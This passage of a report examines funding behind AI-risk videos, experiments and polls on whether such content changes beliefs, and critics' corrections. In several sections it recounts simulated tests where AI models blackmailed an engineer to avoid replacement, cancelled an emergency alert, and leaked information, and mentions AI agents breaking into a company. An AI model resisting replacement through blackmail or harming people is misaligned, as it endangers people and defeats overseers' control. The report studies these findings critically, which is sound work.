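Many of these organisations also depend on one another. Species and Doom Debates supply mentors to Frame, Manifund supports both Frame and Doom Debates, and FLI and ControlAI fund former Frame fellows. A viewer who hears the same claim on four of these channels may therefore think four presenters reached it independently when they learned it from the same people. Shared funding makes their agreement weaker evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

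### What the industry pays for

AI companies' investors and executives have much more money available. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American political committees that can raise unlimited donations), was putting $100 million towards politicians friendly to AI. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. At $100,000 a month, FLI's creator fund would take more than 80 years to spend as much.

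An offshoot called Build American AI campaigns on issues rather than candidates. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group's advertisements asked people for their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China". The group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. As a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that may campaign on political issues, it does not have to name its donors. An advertisement about jobs and China can leave viewers less worried about AI safety without making any claim about a safety test that a fact-checker could correct.

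*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, who criticized the blackmail study, blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". FLI has announced spending of about $1.2 million a year on creators. The Inquirer reports that donors in the AI safety movement spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade, but most of it went towards persuading universities, think tanks, governments and AI laboratories. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC.

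He and his allies have a better argument about conflicts of interest. The super PACs say that the safety movement promotes regulation that would favour Anthropic, and two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI laboratories, but he saw "a real risk" that many of them are too close to the companies to propose measures that would hurt those companies. If he is right, donors' ties to Anthropic are more likely to lead advocates to propose mild measures than to exaggerate the danger.

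### What a payment buys

In the least intrusive arrangement, creators receive no payment. In Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, the French group CeSIA asked for $18,000 to $36,000 to employ someone who would brief YouTubers and put them in touch with scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. The creators would keep their own tone and approach. The adviser could still influence a video by recommending papers and experts, and viewers would see no sponsorship notice because the video had no sponsor. CeSIA's proposal also mentions Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation now called Coefficient Giving, as a sponsor of Kurzgesagt, a large animated science channel.

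In SciShow's case, the money did not change the presenter's stated opinion. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind the channel, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted his audience to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI hype. But the sponsor had still decided that a science channel with millions of viewers would cover this subject, and it could rely on the trust the channel had built on other subjects.

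Rational Animations, which makes animated videos about AI risk, let its sponsor, ControlAI, help write a video. *RA x ControlAI video*, the channel's announcement, says that Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, a written case about the dangers of AI, and ControlAI gave several rounds of extensive feedback. The sponsor thus influenced both the choice of source and the wording.

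The script of Rational Animations' "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?" shows why a viewer might want to know that a sponsor had control over the words. It quotes the 2023 statement in which scientists and company leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then asks why so many of them "expect this", meaning AI that could kill everyone. The statement gave no estimate of how likely extinction was. The video's title is fairly sober, and much calmer than "rampage", which was the choice of a presenter with no sponsor looking over his script, so a sponsor's control over the words doesn't necessarily go with a sensational title.

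Disclosure would help viewers only if they could learn from it which of these arrangements applied. Google's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* distinguishes videos that a creator makes for a company, or that include its message directly, from sponsorships, in which the company pays for some or all of a video without building its message into the content. Rational Animations' collaboration looks more like the first kind. Viewers can't learn from a general notice of paid promotion who wrote the script, who suggested the sources or whether the sponsor saw the title. FLI requires its creators to disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", so they choose the wording. Viewers would learn more from a few words naming the funder and stating whether it reviewed the script than from any label YouTube provides.

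Newspapers have the same problem and sometimes handle it better. The Washington Post story in the Inquirer quoted OpenAI's chief global affairs officer criticising "doomers" and disclosed in the same paragraph that the Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.

The rules are weakest for election campaigns, where much of the industry's money goes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in a separate article on influencers that no federal regulation requires creators to disclose payments for political support on social media, and that only a few states have such rules. Some campaigns have asked creators to hide the payments. Viewers can search a candidate's spending reports, but these often obscure who received the money. If a super PAC paid a presenter to praise a candidate who opposes AI regulation, most viewers would therefore have no practical way to find out.

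### How much of what people see is alarming?

Despite all this spending, alarm may not dominate what people watch about AI. In 2026, the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall and his team tested a broader version of this idea with roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos, which together had more than 2 billion views. In Free Systems' *Memes > Doom*, Hall reported that content embracing AI beat content opposing it by about three to one.

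The team searched for videos posted in 2026 that matched keywords linked to positive or negative feelings about AI. A speech-recognition program transcribed them. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, then removed irrelevant videos, judged whether each remaining one embraced or resisted AI, rechecked those judgements and sorted the videos by topic. To decide how confident a model had to be, the researchers compared samples of its judgements with their own. They weighted each topic by its total views.

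| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

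If the three-to-one ratio also refers to views, existential risk accounts for 8% of a quarter, or about 2% of the total, which would be at most 40 million of the 2 billion views. Hall says that the team weighted topics by reach, but he also says that the videos embracing AI "outnumber" the others, which could mean a count of videos.

The largest category on the positive side is comic clips made with AI, such as dancing pandas. It is the weakest part of the comparison, because a person who laughs at a panda has expressed no opinion about AI. Without the memes, the ratio falls to about 1.7 to 1. A reader similarly commented under the article that using AI to make a video should not count as approving of it. Another pointed out that the team had classified what creators said, not how audiences reacted, so a clip with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints would still count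 as positive. Different search terms would also have found different videos, and Hall published neither the list of terms nor the error rates of the two models.

These weaknesses make the exact ratio unreliable, but even if it were one to one, existential risk would account for only about 4% of views. Hall's figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that fear of extinction dominates popular videos about AI. They also fit poorly with Sacks's explanation for hostility to AI, since the largest group of critical videos was about artists' work. The Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to relationships.

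The analysis doesn't show how videos treat safety research, because Hall's team had no category for it. Nearly every video about a blackmail test could be alarmist even if the whole subject made up a tiny share of views. The examples he gives are not encouraging. Many of the most popular videos on existential risk showed Geoffrey Hinton or other well-known figures giving their opinions. One TikTok showed Ultron, the murderous robot from the Marvel films, while warning of danger if Claude Mythos got "into the wrong hands". YouTube ranks videos separately for each viewer, so a topic with 2% of all views could take up much of the home page of someone who has watched Species to the end.

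## Do these videos change what people believe about AI risk?

These videos probably change beliefs about AI risk a little, though the evidence is indirect. In experiments with text, misleading headlines weakened people's memory of accurate articles, and headlines about human extinction slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause it. No one in the studies described below watched a video about an AI safety test, so a video's effect could be larger or smaller. In polls, AI became a more pressing issue for American voters in September 2026, but real events had just given them reasons to worry.

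### Do people look past the title?

Many people pass on news without opening it. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State and his colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link first. People did this more often with political content, especially when it matched their own politics. Meta, which owns Facebook, supplied the data, and Penn State reports that the team looked only at links that American users had shared more than 100 times.

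The 75% applies to people who share links, not to everyone who sees them. It may include people who had read the article elsewhere, since it is based on clicks within Facebook. Sundar's team thought other platforms would probably show the same pattern but did not test any.

For YouTube, the click-through rate is a more direct guide. It usually ranges from 2% to 10%, so even at the top of that range, nine of every ten impressions get no click. If a video had a rate of 5% and all its views came from impressions, 10 million views would mean 200 million impressions, 190 million of them without a click. The number of people would be smaller, because the same person may see a thumbnail many times. Some impressions are also too brief for the viewer to read the title.

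More people see a video's title than watch the video, but most of them pay the title little attention. People who read it and scroll on get none of the video's explanation, and neither do people who click on the Species video about blackmail and leave within half a minute.

### What a headline does to memory

A misleading headline will mislead people who read nothing else, but its effect on people who go on to read an accurate article is less obvious. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) studied this using headlines that were true but emphasised a minor point.

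In the first experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented articles about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each article reported a slight recent rise within a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline about the fall, and half saw a misleading one about the rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz straight afterwards, the students with the misleading headline answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for the others. With only about 25 students in each half, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 12 points.

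The burglary headline is like a title that gives the 80% from the warehouse test but leaves out the 1% from the comparison condition. The headline and the title are both accurate, but they lead the audience to expect a different story from the one in the full text.

The misleading headlines affected the students' memory more than their conclusions. According to a New Yorker article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual articles noticed the mismatch and allowed for it, so their inferences remained sound. Ecker and colleagues also tested opinion pieces, where Pacific Standard reports that headlines had no effect on memory. But Ecker and colleagues list reasoning and intended behaviour among the things that misleading headlines affected. If the New Yorker is right about the factual articles, that effect must have come mainly from the opinion pieces.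 This would be a reason to worry more about reaction videos, which consist largely of opinion, than about explainers, but findings from students reading columns may not apply to people watching streamers.

In the second experiment, 47 students read made-up crime reports, each illustrated with a photograph of one of the people involved. Sometimes the headline was about a different person. When the photograph showed a victim or prosecutor and the headline was about the criminal, students rated the face less favourably, even though the report made clear who was who. YouTube thumbnails also often show a face beside an alarming title. If the effect carries over, a thumbnail showing a researcher next to the word "murder" could make viewers think worse of the researcher.

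Ecker and colleagues explain these effects partly by reading order. Readers see the headline first, use it to interpret the rest, and then struggle to revise that first impression.

Later experiments tested exaggerated headlines. In the first study in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, 629 American adults saw one of three headlines about white wine and skin cancer. One was accurate, one asked a question, and one was an exaggerated headline from Cosmopolitan's website: "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer." Some participants saw only the headline, while others also read an article that the researchers had edited to describe the modest increase in risk correctly.

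Everyone then answered three questions about facts in the article. Reading it raised the average score by 0.73 points out of 3 with the accurate headline, 0.67 with the question headline, and 0.01 with the exaggerated headline. The researchers concluded that exaggeration leaves an impression that correct information in the text cannot change. That may be too strong, because the gain could also be near zero if people who saw only the exaggerated headline did unusually well on the quiz. Still, among people who read the whole article, those who saw either clickbait headline remembered fewer facts than those who saw the accurate one.

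Three other questions asked participants to apply what they had read, for instance by judging the risk to a man who drinks white wine with dinner every day. People who read the full article did about equally well on these questions whatever the headline. The headline also made no measurable difference to how much risk people thought they faced. But one of the questions about personal risk asked how far participants agreed that their own heavy drinking of white wine put them in danger of skin cancer, and people who drink little wine would disagree whichever headline they saw.

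The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,674 people and three news topics, and again concluded that correct information in an article is probably not enough to undo a clickbait headline. The two sets of experiments suggest that a video's alarming title makes viewers miss some details, such as the control prompts, even if the presenter explains them well. It is less likely to stop viewers who watch the whole explanation from drawing sensible conclusions. The experiments used short texts, though, whereas a presenter can repeat a qualification several times in a fifteen-minute video.

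### What exposure does to concern

The best evidence on worry about AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

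One group of participants read five headlines with opening sentences about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of control). A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. All participants then rated a range of possible outcomes of AI.

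The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. An average rise of a quarter of a point would result if one person in four moved up one point and nobody else changed their rating. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31, a smaller share of the scale, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so at the usual 5% threshold three or four would have appeared significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

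The capability question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, so someone who gave a higher rating might have come to think that AI could end humanity, or that it would. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study and added separate questions about how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be. The headlines still had their clearest effect on the capability ratings.

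The three studies showed no consistent sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first, concern about AI's ability to cause immediate harm rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction, and it did not replicate in the third and largest study. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

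The control group makes this the most reliable of the studies that measure concern, but it may understate the effect of videos. Participants read only a few sober lines, whereas a regular viewer of Species may watch hours of narration with pictures and music. The study may also overstate the effect, because the researchers showed headlines to many people who would ordinarily have ignored them, and asked their questions in the same session. An effect of a quarter of a point could easily fade within a week.

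Emma Hoes framed even this finding when she announced it on X, writing that people cared more about current threats than about "sci-fi doom". The LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* called that wording "totally inappropriate" but accepted the finding. It added that, if anything, the wording made the result more believable, because it suggested that Hoes had no wish to defend people who warn of extinction.

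*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a live event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, answered challenges from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35, and then took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

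That jump looks larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median simply moved from one range to the next. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer at all. The change depended heavily on how much people already knew, or thought they knew, about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
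|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about it before. The pattern is plausible, since an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it. It suggests that alarming videos would change newcomers' beliefs more than those of regular viewers. But 20% of ten experts is two people, and the 15 newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they may not be typical of newcomers.

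Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of the problems with their survey. It had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for something may feel pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If people whom Soares failed to persuade were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate his effect. Soares also had an interest in the outcome because he co-wrote both the book and the paper. The audience was unusual too, since 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

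Noah Wilson, a campaigner for AI safety, ran a pilot study with 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts. The texts covered experts' warnings, the way AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about humans gradually losing control. When asked how the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI, 79% said they were more concerned.

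The study can't support Wilson's claim to have found definitively that outreach works. He asked people how much their minds had changed instead of measuring their concern before and after. He also had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have reported more concern after three minutes on an unrelated subject, or out of politeness to a friend. The story about gradual loss of control had the largest average effect, which would fit Drew Spartz's preference for takeover stories, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

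Studies with weaker designs tend to have more impressive results. Hoes and Gilardi found a small shift, and their estimate should carry the most weight because they had a control group and thousands of participants. An hour of argument could well change beliefs more than five headlines do, but neither the Harvard survey nor Wilson's pilot can show how much more.

### What the polls show

Polls cover the general public, which the Harvard audience did not represent, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. One example is the Seismic Foundation's claim, mentioned earlier, that the public puts existential risk last. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) describe the research in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each asking which of four messages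 was the most compelling and which the least.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last overall. The test compared how persuasive the messages were, with the aim of getting people to sign a petition or contact a politician. It did not measure how likely people think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be. Because people always had to pick a worst message, something had to come last even if they found all 18 convincing. Each theme also had only three messages, and a single badly received line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health.

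Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by psychology, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers that resemble nothing in their own lives. They suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with warnings of extinction. That is hard to maintain after September 2026, when such a warning spread further than any before it. Their argument about personal experience holds up better, because by then people had heard of AI agents attacking a real company.

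People may find messages about existential risk less compelling partly because they rarely see the subject in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the negative effects of AI reported in English-language news from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental ones. However, editors may equally be responding to what their readers care about.

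Many Americans were worried about AI well before the videos about Claude and blackmail. In a nationally representative 2023 survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*). The table shows this result alongside other polls.

| Date | Who answered | What they answered | Result |
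|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US adults (Anthis and colleagues) | Ban AI smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters, in a YouGov poll quoted by Kestin and Soares | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% agreed |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates, also quoted by Kestin and Soares | The same statement | About 40% agreed |
| June 2025 | About 10,000 people in five countries (Trippenbach and colleagues) | Concern about AI's effect on relationships and on jobs | 60% and 57% concerned |

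Trippenbach and colleagues also report that, across several polls, the share of people worried about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60%. This is some evidence that three years of prominent warnings had not made more people afraid. It doesn't rule out an effect from the videos in this report, because most of them came out after the June 2025 survey.

Small changes to a survey question can double the result. Wilson quotes two similar polls. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 44% thought extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Thinking something likely is also different from worrying about it, and 72% of those in the Rethink Priorities survey worried little or not at all about AI.

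The most recent figures come from David Shor, an American political data analyst quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week in September 2026 as in the entire previous year. He also reported that 80% of voters thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival".

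A voter who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% could reasonably agree that AI "could" pose such a threat, so the 64% doesn't mean that two-thirds of Americans expect to die. It also can't be compared directly with the 44% in the YouGov poll, because one question was about a possible threat and the other was about extinction. How much the weekly rise Shor describes matters depends on the starting point. If the share of voters who put AI among their main concerns went from 2% to 4% over a year and then to 6% in a week, his claim would be true, but AI would still be a minor issue.

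AI was still only 22nd of the 39 issues that Shor ranks by importance, roughly level with crime. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, called the change in opinion dramatic but doubted that all of it would hold up.

### Videos or events?

Shor's jump followed two months of alarming news, from the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. Then, in early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

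Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which also criticised the neglect of safety, had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril", had about a million in 48 hours. Coxon was less senior than some of those who resigned before him, and Lichtenberg thought Coxon's argument was not obviously new.

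Wording alone does not explain why similar warnings can differ a hundredfold in reach. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to people already turning against the industry because of data centres. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned, and by September more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. Coxon also had help that the others lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

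Lichtenberg also considers a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. This happens with true claims as well as false ones, so the reach of Coxon's post isn't evidence for or against the risk. Elsewhere in the article, Lichtenberg overstates that reach by treating 100 million views as 100 million accounts. One account can view a post many times, and a view doesn't mean anyone read to the end.

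The role of videos in this is unclear. Coxon's post was text, and it had about ten times as many views as the Species video. Presenters then made videos about the post, as they had about the break-ins, so people met the same events in posts, news reports and videos during the same weeks. A poll on how worried people are cannot separate the effects of these sources. Adding a question about which videos they watch would not solve the problem, because worried people are more likely to click on alarming titles. If a poll found that Species viewers fear AI more than other people do, the channel might have frightened them, or it might have attracted people who were already afraid.

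The timing does suggest that events drove the change. Videos about AI risk had been available for years, yet voters' priorities changed as much in a single week as in the year before it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" similarly stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides that families linked to chatbots. But people learn about events through titles and clips, and a breach that nobody had made videos about might have changed fewer minds. Polls can't separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage.

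An experiment could test whether these videos change what people believe about AI risk. A researcher could show volunteers the same video under one of two randomly assigned titles, then question them about AI risk a week later. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would be due to the title. Comparing them with a third group that saw no video would show the effect of the video itself.

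### More concern is not better understanding

Most research on AI messages measures how worried people are, not what they know. Someone who becomes more worried after watching a video may understand the danger better, or may now wrongly believe that a chatbot tried to kill an office worker.

After the Harvard event, people's confidence in their estimates rose by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. It rose most, by 0.8 points, among those who had known only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make people more confident in one evening without making them well informed, and nobody tested whether the newcomers could now explain the argument.

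Comparisons of experts with the public don't settle whether knowing more about AI affects how much people worry about it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments from a set of 71, which included "AI considers humans as a threat" (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2025). The experts generally thought the developments were more likely to happen, but saw less risk and more benefit in them. That may be because they know more, or because people who choose to work on AI tend to think well of it.

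Brauner and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, people who knew more about ChatGPT and had more education saw AI as riskier. In another, computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it. So a rise or fall in concern can't serve as a measure of public understanding.

People who are very concerned about AI can also hold doubtful beliefs about it. In the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, one in five American adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. To them, the claim that Claude blackmailed an engineer to save its own life will seem natural. A presenter confirms their belief by suggesting, as Asmongold did, that the results bring AI closer to sentience. The survey came two years before the blackmail tests, so videos about those tests cannot have created the beliefs it recorded.

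None of these results shows whether people know that Claude's blackmail took place in a simulation. A survey could find out by asking, for example, whether Claude has ever blackmailed a real employee, whether a model has cancelled a real emergency call, and whether AI agents broke into the systems of a real company in July 2026. On the published evidence, the answers are no, no and yes. The survey would need to cover real incidents as well as tests to identify both viewers who believe every alarming title and viewers who assume every incident was only a test.

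## Who corrects the record, and do corrections work?

Corrections weaken false beliefs but often don't eliminate them, and they often arrive after many people have seen the original claim. The people who correct videos about AI safety include specialist presenters, bloggers, forum members, rival YouTubers and occasionally the video's own maker. Several have made new mistakes, and some have dismissed real findings.

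### Going back to the study

The YouTube channel AI Explained covered the 16-model blackmail study within days of its release. In *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, the presenter, Philip, first tells viewers that language models "won't typically blackmail you". He spends most of the next 26 minutes on the 8,000-word report and its 30 pages of appendices. He reads out Claude's written reasoning as it considers accepting its replacement, asking Kyle Johnson for a discussion, and telling the whole company about the affair, before settling on a veiled threat. Philip points out that the researchers had told the model nobody would see this reasoning and had put the chief executive and the board out of reach for ten hours.

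Philip also explains why OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are missing from the main results. Both models misunderstood the scenario and kept writing emails as a human employee, Todd Anderson, with o3 doing so 91% of the time. After the researchers added an email in capital letters telling the AI not to contact certain colleagues, o3 blackmailed Johnson in 9% of runs. He thinks the six models the researchers dropped from the emergency scenario were also confused. If he is right, not every cancelled alert was a decision to kill.

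He had prepared a video arguing that models increasingly recognise artificial scenarios, but scrapped it after seeing that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it judged the situation to be real.

The video still contains errors, most of which make the study sound more alarming. Philip says that "every model you have heard of" will resort to blackmail, although Llama 4 Maverick never did on the base prompt. He speaks as if all the models in the emergency scenario let Johnson die, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert. He also says that Claude behaved the same when it wasn't asked to consider whether it was in a test as when it judged the scenario real. That is hard to reconcile with rates of 96% and 55%, unless the two experiments used different prompts. In the description of the podcast version, AI Explained goes further than in the episode and promises an account of "how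 all models blackmail, no matter what goal they have".

Simon Willison's blog post took a similar approach in writing. Willison noted that the May test had attracted a lot of media attention, then quoted Anthropic's statement that it had deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. He also quoted its conclusion that safety training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, so his readers got both the finding and its limits. His own summary of the espionage scenario is loose, because it says models leaked information in response to "perceived threats", but they did so even when nobody threatened to replace them.

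Neither is likely to have reached many of the people who saw the word "murder" in the Species title. That video had 10 million views, while Anthropic's announcement on X had almost a million when Philip recorded his episode. People who choose to spend 26 minutes on a study's appendices are probably also more sceptical of headlines than most.

### Where a "70% risk" came from

In 2024 the YouTube channel Digital Engine published a video, narrated by the actor Stephen Fry, about a "$100 billion plan" with a 70% risk of killing everyone. Open Culture recommended the video to general readers in *Stephen Fry Explains Why Artificial Intelligence Has a "70% Risk of Killing Us All"* (2024) without saying where the 70% figure came from, and many of them probably assumed it was an expert's estimate.

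A commenter on a forum about AI risk pointed out that the video attributed the 70% figure to two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The narrator suggested that research by the computer scientists Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton was probably part of the AI's "risk calculations". The commenter called this very misleading about how language models work. A chatbot that gives a probability of extinction produces a plausible answer from its training, usually without calculating anything.

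The makers had also asked for answers that were "entertaining" and "blunt". According to the video, a newer model gave a 40% to 50% chance of extinction. When they pressed it for a frank and realistic answer, it gave humanity a 30% to 40% chance of surviving, which means a 60% to 70% chance of extinction. The new wording raised the estimate by about 20 points without any new evidence about AI.

The commenter was right about the 70% in the title but only partly right in another objection. The video said that, according to Anthropic, deception by AI can be undetectable. The commenter cited later work in which simple probes of a model's internal activity caught deceptive models. But the researchers had trained those models to deceive, so the result doesn't show that probes would catch a model that had become deceptive in some other way.

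Other forum members were more favourable. One found surprisingly few plain errors, but objected to the claim that OpenAI had broken a promise not to work with armed forces, saying the company had only changed its terms of service. Another called the video the best introduction to the subject for newcomers. The critic had commented partly because the earlier responses were all positive, and argued that the forum would have condemned an equally misleading video on the other side. The correction therefore helped people who already knew the arguments, but Open Culture's readers would not have seen it unless they went looking for it.

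### The response videos about SciShow

SciShow's episode *We've Lost Control of AI*, which ControlAI sponsored, had 1.8 million views by April 2026. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, replied with *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. A second response video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, makes many of the same points and extends them to Kurzgesagt and the science presenter Kyle Hill.

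Brown says the "biggest lie" in the SciShow episode is its comparison of AI with the development of nuclear weapons. The sources listed under the second video cover the announcement of nuclear fission in January 1939, the start of the Manhattan Project in June 1942 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. The bomb therefore took about three years from the start of the project, or six and a half from the announcement of fission. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, date to the 1940s, but the design that most chatbots use was published in 2017. Whether AI has developed faster depends on which dates one compares, so the comparison is loose, which is a much less serious fault than lying.

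Brown's objection to the episode's account of Anthropic's bioweapons tests is partly fair. According to the second video's sources, the company had disabled Claude's safeguards, and viewers needed to know that. But disabling safeguards is normal in a capability test. The result is still evidence of what Claude can do, though it provides little evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it.

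A dispute about two public statements shows how a correction can introduce an error. SciShow cited the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk from 2023, which the Center for AI Safety hosts. Brown thought SciShow should have mentioned the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a later statement that covers disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay that draws on Brown's work, went further and wrongly claimed that the statement SciShow cited was not the one "signed by multiple Nobel Prize winners".

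Geoffrey Hinton signed both the 2023 statement and the Red Lines call, as the second video's own source list notes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed the 2023 statement and won a Nobel Prize the following year. The critics have a better argument about numbers, since the list names 11 Nobel recipients who signed only the Red Lines call. But at least three of the 11 are counted through organisations that won the peace prize, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Red Lines call also treats advanced AI as a real prospect, warning that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities".

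The essay also reports that Hank Green read the 2023 statement almost word for word but left out the word "extinction". If so, that part of the sponsored episode was less alarming than its source, although critics accused the episode of exaggerating.

Brown had some reason to ask who paid for the episode, and he disclosed that ControlAI had once approached him about working together. But he also said the group seemed to act as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry", and the evidence for that is weak. The essay argues that the licensing rules ControlAI supports would shut out freely available models and so protect the largest companies. That could happen without ControlAI intending it, and investors in the industry are paying for a campaign against strict regulation.

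The second video calls the idea that AI could cause human extinction "unsupported nonsense". It would be fair to call this forecast "unproven", because no experiment can establish it, but the critics haven't shown that it is false. The title of Brown's video also goes too far, because "lying" means that SciShow knew its claims were false. The essay quotes him under the milder title "SciShow Is Hyping up AI", so he may have renamed the video, or these may be two videos.

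None of these critics measured how many of SciShow's viewers saw their replies. A response video can reach people who never watched the original and still miss most of those who did.

### Dismissing a real finding

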